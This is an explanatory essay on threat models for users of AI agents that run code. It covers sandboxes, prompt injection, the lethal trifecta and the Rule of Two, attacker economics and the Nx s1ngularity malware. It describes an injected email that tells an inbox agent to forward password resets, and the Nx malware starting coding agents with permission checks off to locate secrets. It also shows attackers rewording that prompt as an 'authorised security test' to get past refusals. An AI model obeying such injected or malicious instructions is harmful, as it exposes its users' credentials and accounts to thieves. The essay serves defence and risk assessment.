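# Realistic threat models for ordinary users and developers of AI tools with code execution

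## What an AI agent can reach, and what a threat model asks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It runs a command, reads a file or opens a web page, then uses the result to choose the next step. Many agents can also write and execute code, either on the user's own computer or on the provider's server. Their users include programmers, accountants cleaning up spreadsheets and people sorting through email, and few of them know much about computer security.

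An agent that works on someone's behalf needs access to that person's things. This access creates ways for data to leak, and researchers keep finding new ones. A good deal of security advice covers only whether a leak is possible, not whether it is likely to harm an ordinary person.

### Three common set-ups

The most familiar set-up is a chat assistant that runs code on the provider's server. For example, someone uploads a sales spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asks for a chart, and the assistant writes a Python program, runs it on OpenAI's machines and returns the picture. According to OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, the program can use the files in the session. Users can also add files from linked Google Drive, OneDrive or SharePoint accounts, and ChatGPT then works with the linked account's permissions. Because the program runs on OpenAI's machines, it cannot reach the user's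 hard disk.

The code runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Traffic going out of a machine or sandbox is called egress, and it matters because data can leave this way. According to OpenAI's help page, the Python environment cannot make external web requests. Simon Willison, a software developer who tests and writes about these products, confirmed this in January 2026, with two qualifications. The sandbox could install software packages through a special proxy, and the assistant could fetch a file from the web into it. Both features are meant to bring material in, though in principle any request for a web address also sends a little information out.

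Anthropic gives customers more choice over network access in the code sandbox of its assistant, Claude. They can switch it off, allow package managers plus a list of chosen domains, or allow every domain outside a legal blocklist, which Anthropic describes as the riskiest option. Anthropic says that with network access off, data cannot leave the sandbox "even if something goes wrong".

A coding agent has much more direct access to its user's files. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs on the developer's own laptop. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode it starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits a file or runs a command, except for a few built-in read-only commands. It can write only inside the folder where the developer started it, but it can read files elsewhere on the machine, since programs often depend on libraries stored there.

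A developer's machine usually also holds credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act as someone else. One common kind is the API key, which lets a program use a paid service at the key owner's expense. Developers tend to keep these in ordinary files, where any program running under their account can read them. A credential can also allow more than the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

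Once a coding agent runs a command, that command can send data anywhere the laptop can. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the operating system restricts which files and domains those commands, and any processes they start, can reach. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file and web tools or local MCP servers. These servers are add-on programs that give an agent more tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and they run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these, a developer has to run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine.

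A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access to offer much protection. For the network, Anthropic uses a proxy server outside the sandbox that allows traffic only to approved domains. Without network limits, a command that can read a key can also send it to a website. Without file limits, a command can escape the sandbox by rewriting a start-up file that the laptop later runs with no restrictions.

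The remaining set-up is the personal agent, with access to mail, calendar and browser. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical one called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from anybody, searches old ones for context, and sends replies. Access to a mailbox can also open the user's other accounts, because other services send password-reset links there. If the user is already logged in to sites in the browser, the agent can act as the user on those sites. It can leak data through the product's ordinary functions, by emailing any address, inviting any guest to a calendar event, or submitting a form on any web page. Of the three set-ups, this one reaches the most of a person's private life. It is also the hardest to isolate, because a mail agent that cannot send mail is much less useful.

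### Prompt injection, and two rules against it

All of these agents use a language model that receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one run of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts came from the user. Prompt injection occurs when an agent obeys text in that material as if it were an instruction from the user.

Suppose a stranger emails a man whose AI agent manages his inbox. The email tells the agent that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to the stranger's address and then deleted from the inbox. If the agent complies, the stranger can take over the man's accounts. Sending data to an attacker like this is called exfiltration. This example of prompt injection comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Willison coined the term, and complains that many people now take it to mean jailbreaking, where a user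 tricks a model into saying something its maker doesn't want it to say. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor, so confusing the two hides the fact that prompt injection works against the user.

Planting instructions in a document does not work every time, because models do not always respond the same way to the same text. A developer can also tell the model to ignore instructions in documents, or buy a filter that looks for them. Willison has little faith in either defense, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endlessly many ways and web security standards treat a filter that catches only 95% of attacks as a failure.

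Willison's own remedy, published in June 2025, is to limit what the agent can do. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. An attacker who controls some of that content can then get the agent to send him the private data. GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, offered an MCP server that combined all three abilities. It could read issues that anyone may post on a public project, read the user's private projects, and publish changes where outsiders would see them. Willison tells people who connect tools themselves never to combine the three, because no vendor oversees the combination they end up with.

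Meta turned the same idea into a design rule in October 2025. Its Agents Rule of Two names three properties:

- **[A]** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these within a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work on its own, and at a minimum a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does.

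This allows several designs for Email-Bot. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes [B] but also most of the bot's usefulness. Or it could write to strangers only after its owner has read the draft, which restricts [C]. An agent can also change configuration partway. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

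Willison's rule is about theft, because its third ingredient is a way to send data out. Meta's [C] also includes any change of state, so it covers an agent tricked by an injection into deleting files or paying a deposit. But Meta permits [A] and [C] together, which is harmless only if the agent can't reach anything it could damage. Meta's own examples meet this condition without stating it, since one uses a test environment and the other runs a browser in a restrictive sandbox. Someone who applied the rule literally could give an agent full write access to a folder of "non-sensitive" work while it read random web pages, and could lose the folder.

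Applying either rule means removing the property the user can most easily do without. With a chat assistant, that is usually network access, since the data is already in the sandbox and most spreadsheet work needs no connection. A developer can turn on the sandbox and allow a few domains, though some tools will still run outside it, or keep approving commands by hand. A personal agent often can't lose any of the properties without becoming much less useful, so the remaining option is to approve each outgoing message. Meta concedes that approval can fail when people click through a warning without reading it. It also says that its rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so a user who follows it still has reason to give the agent as little access as the job needs.

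Neither rule estimates how often attacks happen. Willison lists seventeen cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, as examples of a flaw that researchers keep reporting. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the path by which data could leave. The list is good evidence that the weakness is common in products, but it provides very little evidence of how many people lost anything, since a researcher who demonstrates an attack typically has no victim. Counting real injections takes a different kind of study. Meta's rule sorts agents by how much harm a successful attack could do, without estimating whether anyone will try one.

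### The questions of a threat model

Security people usually account for likelihood with a threat model, which is a stated judgement of what is worth protecting, from whom, how likely an attack is, how bad it would be, and what to do about it. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, takes people with no technical background through a threat model in six questions. It helps to answer them for a specific person, such as a freelance web developer who runs a coding agent on her laptop.

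1. *What is worth protecting?* An API key that bills her card, the password to a client's database, the logins saved in her browser. Her half-finished code is probably of no use to anyone else.
2. *From whom?* EFF's examples of adversaries include a boss, a former partner, a government and a hacker on a public network. For her the likeliest candidate is a thief who has never heard of her. If a former partner knows her laptop password, though, that is the bigger problem, and the agent hardly comes into it.
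3. *How bad would it be?* A stolen key could mean a large bill. A stolen database could mean losing the client, and trouble for the client's customers.
4. *How likely is it?* This is the hard one, and she cannot answer it by studying what her agent is able to do.
5. *How much trouble is prevention worth?* A spending limit on the key takes a few minutes. Running everything in a virtual machine costs her some time every week.
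6. *Who can help?* The service that can cancel the key, and the client, who needs to hear quickly if something goes wrong.

EFF distinguishes what might happen from how likely it is. A phone company can read its customers' call records, but the risk that it will post them online to embarrass someone is low. A building could collapse in Stockholm, but the risk is higher in San Francisco, which has more earthquakes. The effort put into protection should depend on both the threat and its likelihood, so valuable possessions on a street with few burglaries may not justify an expensive lock.

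Willison's advice to avoid the combination entirely answers the fifth question on this list without addressing the fourth. It may still be right for some people. EFF contrasts an attorney in a national security case, who may reasonably go to great lengths to protect her messages, with a relative who emails funny cat videos. The attorney is a high-value target, someone visibly valuable enough to an attacker to justify individual effort. Most people are not, and because attacks take time and money, the same vulnerability in the same agent can be a serious danger to her and nearly irrelevant to the relative.

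EFF calls the assessment personal and subjective, and notes that some people find certain threats unacceptable at any probability. A person may not want strangers reading their mail, even if it costs them no money. They can still state that preference and weigh it against the effort of acting on it.

### Exposure and harm

Using one word, such as "breach" or "leak", for both an event and its consequences makes it harder to judge how bad an incident would be. Exposure means that data became readable to someone who should not have it, whether or not anything followed. Harm is a loss that results from an exposure, such as a loss of money, access, work, reputation or safety.

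European law makes a similar distinction in its reporting duties. The General Data Protection Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the organisation in charge of the data to record every personal data breach. Under Article 33, it must also tell the national authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's "rights and freedoms" at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people concerned only when the breach is "likely to result in a high risk".

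*Personal data breaches* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives examples of when a breach must be reported. In one, an insurance agent opens a faulty Excel file and finds he can see the details of about two dozen customers who are not his. He reports it, deletes the file and confirms this in writing. The data is not sensitive and he is bound to secrecy, so the company records the breach and notifies nobody. In another, a burglar steals a USB key with an encrypted backup. That may not be reportable either, as long as the encryption is strong, the decryption key is safe and another copy exists. In a third, an attacker encrypts a hospital's data for ransom without taking any of it out, but surgeons have to cancel operations, so the hospital must tell both the authority and the patients.

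The hospital case shows that security involves more than secrecy. An incident can badly hurt people even if no data leaks, and the same is true when an agent wipes its user's only copy of something.

Under Article 34, an organisation also does not have to tell individuals about a breach if it has since taken measures that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. Similarly, a leaked API key does no harm if its owner cancels it before anyone uses it. A threat model should therefore cover speed of response as well as prevention.

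The EDPB's guidelines list loss of control over one's personal data as a kind of damage, alongside identity theft, fraud and financial loss, and exposure alone can cause that loss. The duty to report breaches falls on organisations, and the GDPR does not cover purely personal activity, so someone whose agent leaks their own mail does not have to notify anyone. The freelance developer, however, must tell her client about a breach without undue delay if she handles customer data on the client's behalf.

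The threshold for reporting a breach may soon depend more on the risk of harm. The European Commission has proposed focusing breach notices on higher-risk incidents and allowing 96 hours for them, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It keeps both changes, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), so authorities too would be notified only of breaches likely to result in a high risk. None of this is law yet, as the Parliament still has to settle its own position, and EU leaders are aiming for the end of 2027.

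## Why most possible attacks never reach most people

The freelance developer could not tell how likely an attack was by studying her agent, because the likelihood depends on whether robbing people like her is a good use of a thief's time. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, studied this problem in a series of papers from about 2010 onwards, long before anyone had an AI agent.

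Most people ignore most security precautions, which leaves plenty of openings for attackers, yet only a small fraction of people seem to lose anything in a given year. Security textbooks traditionally assume that an intruder will use any opening he can find. If that were true for everyone, it would be hard to explain why everyone isn't hacked every day.

### The attacker has to make money on average

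Most people cannot have a persistent attacker of their own, because there aren't enough attackers. Herley makes this argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, written when about two billion people used the internet. Even two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, would have left a thousand users for each one. The traditional threat model instead assumes that each defender faces an attacker who keeps trying until something works, so blocking all but one attack is no better than blocking none.

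Most people face attackers who target a great many people at once and need to make a profit overall. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth, so nobody does it.

The reasoning fits in one line. Let N be the number of people attacked, and d the share of them worth attacking, meaning that they fall for it and have something the attacker can turn into money. Let G be the gain from each of those people, and C the cost of attacking one person, whether or not it works. Then

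profit = N × (d × G − C)

The attack is profitable only if d × G is greater than C. N isn't part of that condition, so reaching more people only increases the size of the profit or loss. Herley derives the same condition in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), though he defines G as what is left after the attacker's costs. He notes that if 1% of people are worth attacking, attacking everybody makes sense only if the net gain from a success is at least 99 times the cost of an attempt.

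Suppose a thief attacks a million people, one in a thousand is worth attacking, and each of those yields $200. He takes in $200,000, or 20 cents per person attacked, which is the most he can spend on each attempt without losing money. At $2 per attempt, perhaps a few minutes of somebody's time, he spends $2 million and loses $1.8 million. At 2 cents, he spends $20,000 and makes a profit of $180,000.

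The same thousand people are vulnerable in both cases, with $200 to lose. When each attempt costs $2, they are safe because the thief can't tell in advance who they are.

Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly grows with the number of people attacked. Examples include phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords, and viruses that spread by themselves. An attack that takes effort for each victim is targeted. Scalable attacks are a minority of the types that exist, but they are nearly all that most people see. However, an attacker can hardly reach millions of people without alerting defenders and rival criminals.

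After a break-in, the attacker still has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley concludes that the shortage of mules, rather than of passwords, limits this kind of theft. He cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers, or 10 to 18 cents for full control of each one.

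This is the most outdated part of the argument. Herley mentions ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key, as another possible strategy that works best on people without backups. Ransomware has since become one of the most popular ways to make money from a break-in. Some of what an AI user keeps on a laptop is also much easier to sell than a bank password.

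### When individual effort pays

A targeted attacker faces the same condition with a much larger C. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he spends $400 worth of time on each victim. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each success has to bring in $400,000 for him to break even. If he can choose his victims well enough that one attempt in twenty succeeds, each success has to bring in only $8,000.

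According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), a targeted attacker needs value to be concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. A high-value target is a person or organisation with enough visible value to be worth individual effort. Wealth and fame are both concentrated like this. Herley says that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, and that a targeted attacker does best to ignore the rest because attacking them lowers his average return.

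Visibility is the harder condition to meet. Everybody knows who the richest people in the world are, but Herley points out that attacking them doesn't reliably make a thief rich, because he also has to get the money out. Less famous targets are hard to identify. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he needs an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among women who don't, even though medicine has had decades and millions of cases to improve the test.

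The Nigerian prince email gets around this problem. Answering replies takes a lot of work, so the scammer wants them only from people who are likely to pay, and a ridiculous story puts off everyone else. An attacker who already has malware on many machines can do even better by looking at what is on each one first. The people behind the tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026 did this when they chose victims from an inventory.

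A developer can be a high-value target without being rich. An attacker who compromises someone with permission to update a package that millions of programs use could reach many of those programs at once. Such people are easy to identify because the package's download page usually names its maintainers.

### Whether language models change the sums

Much of C is the cost of human attention. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models are about to make this cost much lower. At present, they write, an attacker can tailor an attack to one valuable victim or target millions of people with a generic one, but can almost never do both. This is why the average person need not worry about a targeted attack by a well-resourced criminal. A model that reads each victim's files and adapts the attack to them would make it possible to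 target millions of people individually.

In the invented example, using a model to do for 2 cents what a person did for $2 turns a loss of $1.8 million into a profit of $180,000, even though the victims are no more careless than before. If costs really fall that much, the fact that most people have escaped harm so far is poor evidence that they will continue to.

Carlini and colleagues ran several tests of how far costs have fallen. One used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords in them, and about three in ten of its hits were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than one in twenty wrong. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

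They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's mail and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. From one man's messages, it worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer could use that, and no search for keywords or number patterns would have found it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that found it reliably, and running it over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. That is at least $20 for each of the 150 mailboxes, or a hundred times the break-even cost in the invented example.

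Carlini and colleagues searched a million random images from the web for financial information, at about 1 cent each, and found 12 that contained some. The search cost roughly $10,000, so a thief would need to make more than $800 from each of the 12 images, on average, to cover the cost. The researchers say this isn't profitable yet.

The researchers tried the same approach on software that hardly anyone uses. Attackers usually neglect such software because the cost of finding a weakness doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper. For $270, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and flagged 54 as vulnerable. They checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model could not build working attacks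 by itself, and the researchers judged the cost still too high for criminals.

The case for worrying therefore depends on model prices. GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and it was better at finding passwords. Another fall of that size would cut the cost per mailbox from $20 to 20 cents. A model's mistakes don't hold attackers back much either. Inventing things 10% of the time would make a model unusable for a bank but would reduce a thief's income by only 10%.

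Carlini and colleagues did not measure G. They didn't blackmail anyone, so nobody knows how many people would pay or how much. Their mailbox tests also start after the attacker has got into the victim's computer, and getting in has its own cost. Herley's point about turning access into money still holds, since an attacker who learns of an affair must still get the victim to pay.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a real attack from the second quarter of that year, investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud account, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents searched for weaknesses,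 fixed problems as they came up and switched network addresses without the attacker's help. Google also found a server where someone was managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

These agents made bulk credential theft, a familiar kind of attack, easier. As Google described the two cases, neither involved reading private mail or tailoring a threat to one person.

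Attackers also have more to gain. Google's researchers found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The same article describes an attack on METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Somebody found an agent dashboard that METR had left exposed, asked the agent for its API key, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000. Few individuals have a key that could run up such a large bill, but a thief can also use or sell a small key directly, without a money mule.

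Google has tracked a group it calls TeamPCP, which tampers with software packages that developers install and steals credentials from their machines. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group makes money by selling the data directly or by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. It is no longer safe to assume that the credentials on a developer's laptop are worthless, as Herley thought most passwords other than bank passwords were.

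Criminals are already using agents to steal credentials in bulk with less effort. Mass personalised extortion of ordinary people is still a forecast. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can find material for extortion, but the cost was too high in May 2025, and nobody has shown that enough victims would pay. Full automation may be closer. In September 2026 Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. That statement is best treated as out of date, because on 16 November Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", described attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

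### Who receives the attacks

The theory predicts that most people will meet only mass-produced attacks. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test of this prediction. Researchers at Stanford and Google studied 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails that Gmail's filters caught between 7 April and 31 August 2020. The emails went to 17 million users in an average week. For each week, the researchers compared users who had received at least one with a random sample who had received none, and used a regression model to separate the effects of different user characteristics.

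Most phishing looks like bulk mail. In a given week, the median person who received any phishing got one message. The largest tenth of phishing campaigns sent 76% of the emails, and about 90% of all attacks were in English. Although 91% of phishing campaigns sent fewer than 1,000 emails, that doesn't mean they were tailored. Campaigns were also very brief, and the researchers think attackers keep changing them to get past filters.

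Some people still received far more attacks than others. Users whose details had leaked in an earlier data breach at another company had, on average, 5.2 times the odds of receiving an attack, though this figure varied a lot from week to week. The most active Gmail users had about 5.2 times the odds of inactive ones. People aged 55 to 64 had 1.64 times the odds of those aged 18 to 24. People who used only a phone had somewhat lower odds than people with several kinds of device, and the researchers suspect that wealth is part of the reason. The two biggest factors, leaked details and heavy Gmail use, mostly suggest that attackers can find a person's address, as one would expect if they mail every address they can get.

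The study measured who received attacks, not who clicked or lost anything. It covers the first months of the Covid pandemic, when email providers were seeing more phishing than usual, and the authors warn against applying the results to other periods. It also misses attacks that got past the filters. Messages carefully written for one person are probably the most likely to get through, so the study is better evidence about ordinary users than about high-value targets.

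Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is At Risk?*, asked people directly. Their team, led from Google, surveyed 5,001 American adults between 15 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, with quotas to match the national population on age, gender, education, race and region. Respondents said whether they had ever experienced each of ten things online:

| Experience | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
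| Target of a scam or phishing | 49.7% |
| Account hacked | 41.3% |
| Exposed to unwanted explicit content | 32.8% |
| Target of a virus or malware | 31.6% |
| Insulted or treated badly | 29.1% |
| Money stolen | 26.6% |
| Discrimination or harassment over identity | 17.4% |
| Private photos or information shared without permission | 16.3% |
| Stalked | 16.2% |
| Physical threats | 15.7% |

Altogether 74% had experienced at least one of these. This is compatible with Florêncio and Herley's claim that most people escape harm, because they were talking about a single year and the survey asked about a lifetime. If the 26.6% who had money stolen were spread evenly over twenty years online, that would be about 1.3% of people a year, but this is a rough guess because the survey didn't ask when or how often it happened. The answers also depend on what people notice and remember. Only half said they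 had been the target of a scam or phishing, which is surprisingly low for anyone with an email address. Also, 41% said an account of theirs had been hacked, compared with 29% in a Pew Research survey of 9,397 Americans in April 2025.

The two studies differ on age. Young adults were the least likely to receive malicious email in the Gmail data, but had the highest odds of attack in the survey. The most likely reason is that the survey includes harassment, stalking and leaked photos, which usually come from someone with a grudge against the victim.

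### People with an enemy of their own

Herley restricts his argument to attackers who want money. It doesn't cover a former partner who wants to read someone's messages, since he has one target and isn't seeking a profit. He already knows the dog's name, so he can skip the research that makes the attack unprofitable for a stranger, and he may know the laptop password as well.

In the survey, 24% of respondents said they had had a personal relationship with someone who tried to harm them. This group had higher odds of each of the ten attacks. Part of that link is nearly true by definition, since a woman whose ex-husband stalked her would report both the relationship and the attack. But the group is large, and its members' risk has little to do with their value to criminals. Disabled respondents had about twice the odds of being in the group, and people under 45 had roughly four times the odds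 of people over 65.

One respondent had cut off violent relatives and turned them in to the authorities, and believed the relatives were still searching. This person stayed off all social media, including LinkedIn, and said this had kept them from finding better jobs. Few people would accept that tradeoff, but it may well be reasonable for someone whose relatives are looking for them.

Journalists, politicians and activists are easy to identify as targets, and each one is valuable to a government or political opponent even if they have no money. Simoiu and colleagues list them among the people who face heightened risk, and mention the stronger account protections that Google and Microsoft offer them. Restrictive settings such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode make the most sense for this group. They do much less for someone living with an abuser, who can pick up the victim's phone and read it without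 prompt injection.

Other people are valuable targets because they handle someone else's information or money. About 19% of respondents said they had access to sensitive information or money that most others don't. One worked at a law firm, where she read her employer's email and had all his passwords, including those for his bank accounts. If she connected a personal agent to his mailbox, an attacker might be far more interested in his mailbox than in hers.

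Beyond these cases, the survey is less useful for deciding who needs extra protection, because more than four in five people identified with at least one of the ten risk factors it tested, which ranged from fame to a lack of time and money. Some of the links between factors and attacks are also weak. For example, people with access to sensitive resources had only 1.18 times the odds of being targeted by a scam.

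### What a safeguard is worth to its user

Users have their own version of the attacker's sum. In 2009 Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because following it would cost them more than it would save. Let p be the chance of a loss in a given year, L the size of the loss, r the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, and c what the safeguard costs each year, including the user's time. It is worth having if

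p × L × r > c

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has a 1% chance each year of losing $500, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth 0.01 × $500 × 0.5 = $2.50 a year. If she values her time at $30 an hour, that is worth five minutes of her time a year. Spending two minutes to set a spending limit is therefore worthwhile, but spending an hour to set up a virtual machine is worthwhile only if the set-up lasts more than twelve years without needing attention.

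If her agent asks for approval 50 times a day and she spends five seconds on each request, she uses up her five minutes for the year on the second day. After that, it would be sensible for her to approve requests without reading them, which is how Meta says approval fails.

The answer changes with the inputs. A developer with an unlimited API key might face a 2% chance of a $5,000 bill, and a safeguard that removed 90% of that risk would be worth $90 a year, or three hours of her time. The probability is hard to know. Herley advises giving priority to attacks that are clearly succeeding already. Everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks, because they reach everyone. He suggests people consider neglecting targeted attacks where the attacker can't tell good victims from bad, where good victims are rare, or where the proceeds are hard to turn into money. His example is a spy who reads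 a password off somebody's screen, and he guesses that perhaps one screen in 100,000 would be worth the trouble. He accepts that some of these judgements will turn out to be wrong, and the answer can change within a year, as the price of stolen AI accounts shows.

The same sum of money can mean a different L for different people. In the American survey, 38.6% of people said they didn't have the time or money to recover if something bad happened to them online. For them, a $500 loss might mean missing the rent, so a safeguard could easily be worth an hour of their time even if it isn't worth an hour to a well-paid programmer.

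The formula also counts only the user's own losses. If the freelance developer leaks her client's database, most of the harm falls on the client's customers, who had no say in how much time she spent protecting it. A safeguard that isn't worthwhile for her alone can still be worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted, so the client has a reason to require it in the contract.

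## Malware in the Nx packages, August 2025

Nx is a free tool that JavaScript programmers use to build and test large projects. They install it about six million times a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On the evening of 26 August 2025, attackers published versions of Nx on npm that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The malware uploaded the stolen data under names beginning with "s1ngularity", and people often use that name for the incident.

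This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches users through software or updates they already trust. Such attacks scale well because the attackers have to break in only once.

### How the thieves published their versions

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is Nx's own account of the break-in. GitHub can run a project's scripts automatically when an outsider proposes a change to the code. One of Nx's scripts pasted the title of each proposal into a shell command, so a command hidden in the title would run too. The script also ran with Nx's permissions instead of the outsider's, and these included write access because Nx still had an old default that GitHub had tightened only for new projects.

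The attacker put a command in a pull request's title and used the access it gave them to plant a second script. That script ran inside Nx's publishing process and copied the npm token, the credential that lets its holder release new versions. Nx had already removed the faulty title check from its main branch, but according to its security advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, the team believes the attacker targeted an outdated branch that still had it.

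The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 pm Eastern time and the last at 8:42 pm. By 10:44 pm npm had removed nearly all of them, though two minor packages stayed up until the next morning. The malicious versions lacked provenance, a signed record of which build system produced a package, so Nx could tell that they hadn't come from its own process. But npm lets people install packages without provenance, so people could still install the malicious versions.

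Some victims never typed an install command. The Nx team found that Nx Console, its add-on for the code editor VS Code, had been installing the malicious versions by itself, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025).

### What ran on installation

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs the package, with all of that person's access. The script in the malicious Nx versions collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep API keys. If the victim was logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, the script then created a public repository (a project's store of files) on the victim's account and uploaded the secrets there.

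This meant the thieves didn't need a server that someone could trace. It also meant anyone could download and read the secrets, because the malware had only encoded them in a standard format that is easy to reverse. The malware also added a shutdown command to the files that a terminal reads when it opens, so a victim's computer could turn off whenever they opened a terminal.

The malware also checked for three command-line AI agents: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the agent with the permission checks turned off and instructed it to search the disk for the kinds of files that often contain secrets. The agent was to write a list of their locations so that the malware could upload the files.

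The malware's attempts to use AI agents usually failed. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counted 366 machines on which the malware tried to use an agent, and the agent wrote the list of files on 95 (26%). GitGuardian, which scans GitHub for leaked credentials, thinks many of the agents refused. The cloud-security company Wiz reported in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but in almost a quarter of its runs a default setting kept it inside the project folder. Other agents had run out of credit, or searched only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers reworded the prompt during the evening, and a version that described the task as an authorised security test led to more refusals.

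In its sample of victims, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware uploaded. GitGuardian found more than 1,100 working secrets in all the stolen data. The two companies studied different samples, but the AI step probably accounted for less than a tenth of the working secrets stolen. The rest came from ordinary code that searched well-known places. The script could already read the user's files, and an agent only helped it decide which ones mattered, so uninstalling Claude or Gemini would have done little to protect most victims.

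### What a typical developer lost

The malware published secrets from more than 1,700 users, according to Wiz. An unknown number of others ran it without losing anything, because it uploaded only when it could create a repository. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, a little over two per victim, and one of them was almost always a GitHub token. Keys for npm, Amazon's cloud service AWS and OpenAI were also common.

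GitHub deleted most of the repositories within a day, but this didn't cancel the credentials in them. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Wiz followed the GitHub tokens for longer:

| When | GitHub tokens still valid |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August | almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | almost 80% |
| After GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk, by the evening of 30 August | about 5% |

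In a day and a half, the victims and their employers cancelled only about one token in ten. GitHub then cancelled most of the rest within another day. Many victims probably didn't know about the theft, and GitHub had removed the clearest sign of it by deleting the repositories. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known about it.

The delay mattered because the thieves came back on 28 August and used the stolen GitHub tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Neither company explains the difference. About a fifth of the repositories in GitGuardian's count contained at least one secret, and 11,168 of those secrets still worked, about ten times the number of working secrets the malware had taken from people's machines.

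About a third of the 480 accounts Wiz counted belonged to individuals, so roughly 160 people, about one in ten of the original victims, had their private code published. For the rest, the harm was mostly the time spent replacing credentials and cleaning up the computer. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, and neither company describes an individual who lost money. Some people may have lost money later, since anyone who copied an OpenAI key could run up charges on the owner's account.

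### From one laptop to an employer's cloud

The other two thirds of the accounts, about 320, belonged to organisations. One organisation lost control of more than 700 repositories. An organisation could be exposed by a single employee who had the malware on a laptop and access to its code, even if it had not installed Nx on its servers.

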